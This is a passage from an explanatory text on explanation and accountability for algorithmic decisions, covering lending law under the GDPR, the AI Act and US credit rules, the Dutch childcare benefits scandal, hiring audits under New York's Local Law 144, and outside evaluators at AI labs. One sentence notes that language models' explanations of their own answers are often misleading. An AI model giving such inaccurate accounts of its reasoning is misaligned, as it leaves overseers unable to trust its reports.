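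An Austrian court had to decide what further information the company must give CK. It appointed an expert, who said she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said she should also receive a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her.

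The CJEU instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result, citing recital 71 in support. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how those data led to the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to find and in plain language. The organisation must provide it even if the system is complex.

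Sending people a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough, because most people would not be able to understand it. The experiments on apartment prices support the Court, since the people who saw all eight weights of a simple formula were worst at guessing its results. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's it could be enough to state how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. This would be a counterfactual explanation, so the organisation could choose which changes to mention.

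These requirements closely match the definition of an explanation as accurate about the decision maker and understandable to its audience. An account of principles the company did not "actually" apply would be inaccurate, and a page of algebra would not be understandable. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one described to CK, the company also has to explain the difference.

But the Court did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, although the Austrian court had asked about this. She can check her personal data, because Article 15 separately gives her access to them, but she will usually have to rely on a regulator or a court to check whether the account of the logic is true.

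### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell CK any more. Austrian law supported the company by generally denying access to personal data if access would endanger a business secret.

The CJEU rejected such a general rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person should see. The person may get only part of it, but the company cannot decide this alone. According to the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should not result in "a refusal to provide all information".

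This is a form of tiered access in which an outsider can overrule the company's claim of secrecy, but it may be slow. CK's case began before October 2019, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025. Most people would not find a dispute that long over a phone contract or a small loan worth the trouble. However, companies should seldom need to claim secrecy, since a counterfactual explanation reveals little about the model.

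### Article 86 and the proposed change to the GDPR

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, which is the bank in the loan case, must provide the explanation.

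Article 86's main advantage over the GDPR is that it also covers decisions people make based on a system's output. A bank therefore can't avoid it by having a loan officer approve every refusal. But the article applies only where other European law does not already provide the same right, and it does not itself give people a right to contest the decision.

It is less clear when applicants can use Article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is among the postponed rules, which will apply to credit scoring from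 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense, so applicants would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

In the meantime, a directive on consumer credit lets consumers ask for a clear explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them with automated processing, even if the decision is only partly automated. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed a separate Digital Omnibus on data, which would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the existing prohibition, which allows only limited exceptions.

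In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text that member states were discussing appeared to drop the change to Article 22. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* notes that they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 and the two rulings still apply until a new law takes effect.

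### The American duty to give reasons

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals decades before the GDPR. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to prevent discrimination in lending. The Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. These requirements apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

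The reasons a lender gives must be the real ones. Regulation B expressly bars lenders from telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter stating only that 27% exceeds 20% would be illegal. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible federal agency, added that lenders could not use the excuse that their algorithm was too complex to understand.

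The official commentary on the rules is less demanding about content. It states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying that the employment was too short.

The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. They may compare the applicant with all applicants, or only with those who barely passed. For the four-weight formula, the comparison with an average applicant in the previous section gave 0.60 for debts, 0.42 for the missed payment and 0.40 for the short time in the job. Suppose the people who barely passed spend 38% of their income on debts, have missed 0.4 payments and have held their jobs for three years, on average. The contributions are then:

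- debts: 4 × (0.40 − 0.38) = 0.08
- missed payment: 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36
- time in the job: −0.1 × (2 − 3) = 0.10

Debts rank first in one comparison and last in the other. A lender with only three facts can list them all, but if it has 150 facts and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison may determine which reasons the applicant hears about. The comparison with people who barely passed seems more useful to an applicant who wants to get a loan next time.

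### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose the bank used the four-weight formula and refused the applicant automatically. No court has approved the following wording, but a European bank that received a request under the GDPR could answer like this:

> We used an automated system to assess your loan application. It estimated a 27% risk that you would not repay the loan, and we refuse applications with a risk above 20%. The system used three facts: you spend 40% of your income on debts, you missed one payment in the last two years, and you have been in your job for two years. Higher debts and missed payments raise the estimate, and a longer time in the same job lowers it. If you had not missed a payment, the estimate would have been 17% and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if your debts had taken up 30% of your income. If any of these facts is wrong, please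 tell us and we will correct it. You can give us your point of view, contest the decision and ask a member of our staff to review it. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

An American bank could meet its duty with a much shorter notice, here using standard phrases from the sample form in Regulation B:

> We cannot approve your loan application. Our principal reasons are excessive obligations in relation to income, delinquent past or present credit obligations with others, and length of employment. We obtained some of this information from the credit bureau named below. The bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute anything in it that is wrong. Federal law prohibits us from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race, sex or age. The agency named below enforces this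 law.

The rules behind the two letters differ in these ways:

| | GDPR | US credit rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Any refusal of credit, by a person or a model |
| How the applicant gets the explanation | By asking for it | The lender sends it, or tells the applicant how to ask |
| Content | Data used and the logic actually applied, in plain language | Specific principal reasons |
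| What would have changed the result | One acceptable way to explain | Not required |
| Human review | Yes, if the bank relies on a contract or consent | Not required |

The European letter explains the decision better because it connects the facts to the result. The American applicant learns that debts counted, but not whether slightly lower debts would have changed the result or whether the missed payment alone decided it. "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" is also hard to recognise as one late payment in March.

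However, people are more likely to receive an explanation under the American rule, because it covers refusals by loan officers as well as by software, and applicants do not need to know that they have a right to ask. An applicant who believes that the missed payment is a mistake can act on either letter, but one who wants to know what to change before applying again needs the European letter and has to request it under the GDPR.

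## Accountability: who must answer, to whom, and with what consequences

An applicant who gets a clear and accurate explanation may still think the bank was wrong to refuse the loan. The applicant then needs someone who can make the bank defend its decision and who can act if the defence is poor. Accountability is the relationship that makes this possible.

### Bovens's definition

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I required English landholders to list what they owned. Rulers were then calling their subjects to account, but citizens now expect to hold their rulers to account. Bovens complains that the term has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", which people use for almost any kind of good conduct.

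Bovens defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an agent and a forum, the person or body to whom the agent must answer. The agent has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the agent may face consequences. Many later writers on AI have adopted this definition.

Under this definition, publishing a report on its lending does not make a bank accountable, because the report addresses nobody in particular and so no one has the job of questioning it. Briefing journalists only when there is good news does not make it accountable either, because the bank is under no obligation to brief them. Consulting customers before buying a model also falls outside the definition, because they are advising on a plan rather than judging what the bank did. Bovens accepts, however, that people behave differently when they expect questions later,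 so accountability for past decisions also affects future ones.

### Conditions, features and goals

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, start from the same definition and identify three conditions that make accountability possible:

- Authority recognition: the agent has a task to do for someone and accepts that the forum may call it to account. Without this, it reports only as a favour.
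- Interrogation: the forum can examine the agent's conduct from outside. Someone who answers only to their own conscience is not accountable.
- Limitation of power: the forum's monitoring and judgement restrict what the agent can do with the power it has.

Authority recognition is a little awkward to apply to the bank. Novelli and colleagues assume for simplicity that the forum also delegated the task, as voters delegate power to a government. But neither the applicant nor the data protection authority delegated anything to the bank. Bovens avoids this problem by pointing out that courts and professional bodies act as forums without having delegated anything. For the bank, it seems enough that the law gives the data protection authority a right to ask and that the bank accepts that right.

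Novelli and colleagues then describe each accountability relationship using seven features. The loan case involves at least two such relationships, because the bank answers for the refusal and the software company answers for the model.

| Feature | The refusal | The model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context (in what field?) | Consumer lending, with a model scoring each applicant | The supply of credit-scoring software |
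| Range (about what?) | The 20% limit, the facts on file and the decision to rely on the model | The training data, design and testing |
| Agent (who answers?) | The bank | The software company |
| Forum (to whom?) | The data protection authority and the courts | The bank, as a customer |
| Standard (by what measure?) | The GDPR and laws against discrimination | The accuracy promised in the contract |
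| Process (how?) | The applicant complains, the authority investigates and the bank replies | The bank asks for test results and questions the engineers |
| Implications (what follows?) | Corrected data, a new decision, compensation or a fine | A repaired model, a refund or a lost contract |

In their own loan example, Novelli and colleagues treat the customer as the forum, who requests an explanation and may get the decision revised. But an applicant acting alone can only ask questions and form an opinion. The table includes the authority and the courts because they can make the bank change something.

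Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, argues that there can be no accountability without a standard, because the forum would have nothing to judge the conduct against. But the standard is rarely perfection. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes and then takes 25. The passenger has no grounds for complaint, even if 20 minutes was possible. Likewise, any lending model will refuse some applicants who would have repaid. The bank need not answer for every such mistake, but it should answer if the model makes many more of them than the bank accepted in advance.

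Accountability can serve four goals. Compliance means the bank and the software company meet the rules. Report means they record what they did and can explain it. Oversight means someone examines the evidence, and enforcement means consequences follow. Legislators often emphasise some goals over others. Novelli and colleagues found that the draft AI Act gave priority to compliance and oversight before anything goes wrong. An applicant who has already been refused depends more on report and enforcement.

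### Responsibility, liability, transparency and explainability

Accountability differs from moral responsibility, which concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame, and from legal liability, which concerns whether the law makes someone pay or suffer a penalty. People often confuse the three. Accountability also differs from merely causing something. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people on a bus meet and later marry because a third passenger did not take the seat between them. The third passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ask them to justify it.

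Each of the five notions can occur without the other four, or nearly so:

| What is present | Case |
| --- | --- |
| Moral responsibility | An engineer realises that a black-box model will misjudge self-employed people and keeps quiet. No law or contract required her to speak up, and nobody ever asks her. |
| Legal liability | A delivery robot breaks a window for reasons nobody can discover. Its owner was not at fault, but the law makes owners pay for such damage, and the insurer pays without asking questions. |
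| Transparency | A developer publishes a neural network with its test results. It harms no one, nobody can explain its outputs, and no one has the right to demand answers. |
| Explainability | A student writes the four-weight loan formula as an exercise and leaves it in a drawer. |
| Accountability | A bank's new head of lending answers to the board, in private, for a black-box model that her predecessor bought. She did nothing wrong and broke no law, but the board can question her and cut her budget. |

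The last case still involves some transparency, because the board needs information to make a judgment. Accountability therefore always requires a little transparency towards the forum, though not towards the public. It does not require an explainable model. The head of lending cannot say why the network refused a particular applicant, but she can say how the bank tested it and why the bank still uses it. The board may well decide that "we can't explain it" is a poor justification for using such a model on loans.

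### Whether accountability needs sanctions

Consequences, the last part of the definition, are the most disputed. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." His model is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 under which 25 barons could question the king of England and use force if he refused to put things right. Without that threat, the king could have ignored them.

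Bovens agrees that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. But he writes of "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone yet still obtain redress for people. Consequences can be as informal as having to explain oneself on television. They can also come from someone other than the forum, as when a parliament acts on an auditor's findings.

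Lindberg requires only that the forum be able to punish an agent that refuses to explain its conduct, not that it be able to punish the conduct itself. By this standard, a bank is accountable for its 20% limit if it can be fined for not explaining the limit, even if nobody could fine it for choosing a bad one. Lindberg rejects definitions that include no sanctions, because agents would then answer only as much as they liked.

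Other researchers treat accountability as a matter of degree. Cranefield and Oren cite Jonathan Fox, who calls it "soft" when a forum can demand answers and "hard" when it can also impose sanctions or compensation. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that a detailed account need not lead to serious debate or consequences. Soft accountability can still be useful because the answers may reach a journalist or court that can use them.

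Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a sanction. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, think that "sanction" has to include moral blame and lost customers to fit how people talk about AI ethics. But on that reading, almost every company is accountable. Kun criticises Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato for wanting to let developers release AI without permission and to rely on customers to reject bad products. He compares this to a king telling his barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. Our loan applicant has even less power than those barons, because the software company's customer is the bank.

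A more useful test is whether the agent can ignore the forum's verdict without consequences. An ombudsman passes this test if parliament usually acts on the findings, but a company's ethics board does not if managers can ignore its advice without anyone hearing about it.

### Many hands and many eyes

Even a forum with strong powers has to identify the right agent to hold accountable. Bovens describes how decisions in large organisations pass through many people, and how those who shaped them often leave before anyone notices a problem. Outsiders then struggle to work out who contributed what. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands.

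Suppose our applicant's missed payment was a clerical error. A clerk entered it, an engineer decided that the network should use missed payments, a manager set the 20% limit, and a loan officer refused the loan without checking. Each of them can point to the others. Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can respond:

- It can hold the whole organisation to account, for example by fining the bank.
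- It can hold the person at the top to account for everyone below.
- It can hold any member to account for what the group did.
- It can hold each person to account for their own contribution.

The last approach is the fairest, but it requires the forum to trace each contribution. Rerunning the application without the missed payment shows whether the clerk's error decided the case, even with the neural network. Finding out why the network disadvantages a whole group is much harder. Novelli and colleagues list biased training data, bugs, programmers' errors, misuse and existing social discrimination as possible causes, and several may contribute at once. If nobody can separate their effects, the engineer can blame the data, the company can blame the bank, and the bank can blame the network.

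Secrecy has the same effect. Kun describes how the Houston school district used a company's software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over these ratings, but neither they nor the district could find out how the software produced them. So the district could not justify its decisions. The teachers won in court about ten years after the software was introduced.

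Loi and Spielkamp argue that delegating a decision to any computer can cause accountability problems, even if the system isn't a black box. In their example, a personnel officer uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers have trained her badly, given her too little time and encouraged her to use the tool for everything. If a rejected applicant asks for reasons, the officer can answer honestly and still give a bad justification, because she doesn't know that the tool is unsuitable for that job. The managers share the blame, but nobody has the right to question them.

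Holding the organisation to account avoids much of this, since the forum doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault. In the loan case, however, the two organisations can still dispute which of them is responsible. A law or contract that sets out in advance what each must answer for would help more than an investigation afterwards.

The converse is the problem of many eyes, in which one agent must answer to several forums with different standards. The bank's shareholders want fewer defaults, an equality body wants similar refusal rates across groups, and the data protection authority wants the bank to hold less data. The bank needs ethnicity data to compare refusal rates across ethnic groups, but the data protection authority may not want it to hold that data. Procedures can also pile up until they take more effort than they are worth. Lindberg notes that several scholars nevertheless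 see overlapping forums as a stronger protection against abuse. They are probably right if each forum knows what the others cover, but otherwise each may assume that another is watching.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays and polices childcare benefits, introduced a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model used citizenship as one input and gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. The officials handling these cases could not see what information had produced a score.

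A missing signature on a childcare contract could lead the authority to treat parents as fraudsters and demand large sums back at once. The authority also had to show that its methods paid for themselves, so it had a reason to recover money even when an accusation was wrong. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes, and some marriages broke up. Amnesty International stresses that the model was only one cause, along with harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and officials who did not act on warnings.

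Parents, courts, the National Ombudsman, the data protection authority and parliament could all have called the tax authority to account. But parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, and journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the model, or even about its existence. Oversight was also split among many bodies, which together saw very little. The scandal became public in 2018, a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

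Of the three conditions, interrogation failed first. Authority recognition existed at least on paper, since a tax authority answers to courts and parliament. Limitation of power then failed because the bodies that could have restrained the authority did not know what it was doing. Yet better answers alone would not have saved every family, because in some cases the fault lay in the standard itself. An official could have truthfully told a parent that a signature was missing and that, as the authority read the law, the parent had to repay everything.

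The aftermath also shows why punishing an agent and helping its victims are separate matters. Cranefield and Oren distinguish four remedies: correcting the original failure, imposing sanctions, compensating victims and preventing a repeat. The political sanction came quickly, although the prime minister stayed on for months as a caretaker. Compensation has taken much longer. In 2021, the cabinet offered victims a fixed sum, which Amnesty International criticised for ignoring individual circumstances and the harm of discrimination.

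The compensation scheme then had its own accountability problem. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie* (2026), by the Dutch news programme Hart van Nederland, reported the newspaper NRC's findings that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each €30,000 or more. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer as a result. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen* (2026) reported that by September 2026 one foundation was handling about 300 claims a month for additional compensation, but needed to handle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. A promised review of every case in which children had gone into care would not happen for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

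Some victims are still establishing who owes them what. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti ask the government about a judgment a Hague court published on 25 November 2026. The children of an affected parent had sued, and the court held the state liable for the harm they suffered.

### Whether an AI system can answer for itself

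Although the human agents are hard to identify, Kun recommends that the forum question a responsible party, such as the developer, rather than the AI system itself. Any sanction should lead that party to improve the system. Kun recommends this even though he considers AI an agent, since it can decide who gets a loan or steer a vehicle.

Cranefield and Oren go further and want software agents to give accounts themselves and demand them from others. They imagine robots from several countries helping after an earthquake. A supply robot makes way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late, while the wounded get worse. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots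 and sends a large drone with the supplies.

People in this story must answer for their decisions too. The operator also postpones the drones' maintenance to let them map more often, and several stop working. A supervisor investigates, finds that the operator never consulted a technician, and makes it compulsory to do so.

The scenario is invented, and Cranefield and Oren list many unsolved problems. A robot would have to select which records to keep before anyone knew what questions would be asked. It would then have to summarize those records in a form a person could understand. Whoever judged the case would have to choose remedies without overloading every robot with new rules, as Cranefield and Oren think universities have done to their staff.

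Loi and Spielkamp, by contrast, hold that only humans can be accountable, at least until machines have the features needed for human-level agency. Using AI means delegating a task, and the choice to delegate remains a human action for which someone must answer. Lindberg's less absolute test requires an agent to have some discretion, which rules out a puppet carrying out someone else's will. The test also rules out the four-weight formula, but it does not clearly exclude a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, because such a system has some discretion.

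Such a system could meet part of Bovens's definition. It can answer questions and a forum can judge its conduct, although language models' explanations of their own answers are too often misleading for a forum to accept them unchecked. It is harder to make the system face consequences. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to work harder at tasks for which it could face a sanction, but only if its designers build it to avoid sanctions. An operator can retrain a system or switch it off, which may prevent a repeat, much as repairing a faulty brake does. But the system has no money to compensate the applicant, and switching it off is no substitute for a resignation by the people who chose to use it.

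It therefore makes sense to have AI systems keep records and answer questions in an inquiry, while a person or organisation remains accountable. Otherwise a bank could blame its model, replace it and keep the managers who set the limit.

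## Audits, impact assessments and other means of holding AI makers to account

If the refused applicant complains, the data protection authority can act as the forum, the body that makes the bank explain itself. It needs evidence to check the bank's answers. Records let it reconstruct the refusal. An assessment written before the bank bought the model shows which risks the managers knew about, and an audit shows how the model treats thousands of applicants. Incident reports alert the authority to failures that nobody has complained about. If the bank's answers are poor, the applicant needs a remedy, such as a new decision or compensation.

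### Records and named owners

The most basic form of record-keeping is a log. For our applicant, a useful log would record the facts as the model received them, the version of the model, the 27%, the limit in force that day and the name of the loan officer. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, credit-scoring systems will have to log events automatically, and the organisations using them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

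Organisations also need to record the decisions people make about a system. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) describes how technical teams at the BBC keep "decision logs" for their recommendation software. The logs help data scientists and editors agree on their choices. If the bank kept such a log, the authority could find out who set the 20% limit and why.

Management standards make this kind of record-keeping part of a wider system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers similar topics under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.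 It is voluntary and, unlike the ISO standard, offers no certificate.

Both reduce the problem of many hands, because someone has to assign each task to a named person. But an ISO certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so the bank could earn one while using a mediocre model if it had assessed the risks and recorded why it accepted them.

### Assessments before use

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. This is a questionnaire about the system, its data and its possible effects. The system's score, as a percentage of the maximum, places it at one of four levels. At level II (26–50%), software may make the decision alone. At level III (51–75%), an official must make the final decision.

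The department can also earn points for precautions such as consulting people or testing the data for bias. If it earns at least 80% of these points, its risk score falls by 15%. That would move a system that scored 55% down to level II and remove the requirement for a human decision. The department answers the questions itself, so it has a reason to rate its own precautions generously, but it must publish the results, which lets outsiders challenge them.

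Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders and some insurers. They will have to describe how they use an AI system, which groups it may affect, what harm those groups could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They will have to report the results to the national supervisory authority, but the article doesn't require them to publish the results. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027.

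An early assessment is valuable mainly because it limits later excuses. If the bank wrote in 2028 that the model might misjudge self-employed people, it could hardly claim in 2030 that nobody had foreseen the problem. But an assessment is only a forecast, and the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead, so someone still has to examine how the system actually behaves.

### How an audit runs

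Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). It has five stages, which the software company could apply to its loan model before selling it:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the model is for, which principles it should meet and whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they identify everyone involved in building it and find out who made which choices.
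3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents, including a model card and a datasheet, which records where the data came from and how the company processed them.
4. Testing: they look for failures, for example by trying unusual applications or comparing error rates between groups.
5. Reflection: they weigh the results against the principles and agree with the engineers on what to fix.

Internal auditors can see a model's weights, question the engineers, and stop a bad product before release. But they work for the company, which can ignore their findings or keep them secret.

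External auditors have to do more work than internal auditors to get started. Kun summarises a study by Victor Ojewale and colleagues (2024), who interviewed experts, reviewed 435 audit tools and divided an audit into seven stages: discovering harms, choosing standards, gathering information through access the company provides, gathering it without that access, analysing performance, communicating the results and campaigning for change. The first stage includes finding out that a system exists, which an internal auditor already knows.

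Auditors can gather information from outside by adapting a method from research on discrimination, in which two people who differ only in, say, ethnicity ask a landlord about the same flat. For the loan model, auditors would submit pairs of invented applications that differ in the same way. The last stage, campaigning, is the closest this scheme comes to a sanction, but it is a weak one because the auditors can only hope that someone with more power reacts.

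Kun's example of accountability done well is an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for employers. In 2020, outside researchers examined its code with the help of its staff. They checked whether the company correctly tested its models for discrimination, whether demographic data had leaked into training, and whether an attacker or a careless employee could produce an unfair model. They agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before publishing it, and the company passed. None of the audit's five questions covered whether the scores predicted job performance, so a candidate rejected for no good reason would learn little from the result.

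An audit can make a company look accountable when it isn't, which critics call audit-washing. The risk is greatest when the company chooses both the auditor and what the audit examines.

### The four-fifths test

Pymetrics tested for discrimination using the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often.

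Suppose a hiring tool assesses 200 men and 150 women and passes 60 of the men and 39 of the women. The pass rates are 30% and 26%, so the impact ratio for women is 26/30, or 0.87, and the tool meets the rule. If it had passed 35 women, their rate would have been 23.3% and the ratio 0.78, below the threshold.

With so few applicants, a ratio of 0.78 is weak evidence of discrimination. Even if the tool gave men and women the same chance, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. With hundreds of thousands of applicants, a ratio of 0.87 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, yet the tool would still meet the rule. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

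Missing data can change the result too. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool passed five of them.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out the 50 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 39 of 150 (26%) | 0.87 |
| If all 50 were women | 60 of 200 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 0.73 |
| If all 50 were men | 65 of 250 (26%) | 39 of 150 (26%) | 1.00 |

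An auditor who leaves these people out would report 0.87 in every case.

### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

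The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply. Other discrimination laws still apply, and publishing such a figure could help someone sue under them. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it.

The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

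In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law a few months after it took effect. They had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Through this search and a follow-up survey, they found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

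This does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have reasonably concluded that theirs was exempt, and others may have sent notices only to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether these employers obeyed the law, which is itself a serious failure in a law meant to inform the public. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

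The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market failed the four-fifths rule and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer in New York removed a report showing two ratios below 0.8, although the employer may just have stopped using the tool.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected the 116 audits they could find by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so comparing the two required a saved copy of the old one. Most audits reported ratios that met the four-fifths rule,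 but many of the tools could have failed it once the researchers allowed for missing demographic data.

The required measure can also fail to reflect how employers use a tool. For software that scores candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the impact ratio is 1. But men could still have 45 of the 50 highest scores, and an employer that interviewed only the top 50 candidates would then interview only five women.

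Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that under the city's rules auditors must work out for themselves how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially hard because most employers rent their tools from software companies, which hold the models and training data but have no duties under the law.

Enforcement was also weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, although candidates seldom know that a tool has assessed them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, covering the two years to June 2025. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff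 found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line never reached the department. The department also had not consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

Local Law 144 therefore gave the public some information but did little else for accountability. Auditors had no required standard to judge tools against, and the department barely questioned anyone. Some of this is easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive of audits in a standard format, so that people would at least not have to search company websites for them. A clearer rule on which tools the law covers would probably help more, because the department could then treat a missing audit as a violation.

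Other laws require broader audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) contrasts the New York law with the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which auditors check whether very large online platforms meet their duties under the act.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The largest AI developers have recently begun giving outside evaluators much better access than New York's auditors get. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

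A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model OpenAI was about to release.

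These arrangements provide the first parts of accountability, since the evaluators can obtain information that no outsider could, question the people who built the system and publish a judgement, but they cannot impose consequences. A bank examiner can report a serious problem to a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that customers, lawmakers or the company's own staff respond.

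Access also depends on agreements with the companies being examined. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators whom a company funds or commissions are not truly independent, because the company chooses the assessment and controls its terms. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports addresses part of this objection, and a law that guaranteed access would address more of it.

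### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Companies often refuse access to protect trade secrets or personal data. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could sometimes address this problem by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for using such proofs in audits.

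Suppose the software company wants to prove, without revealing the weights, that the four-weight formula produced our applicant's refusal. It first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but if the company later switches to different ones, the mismatch can be detected.

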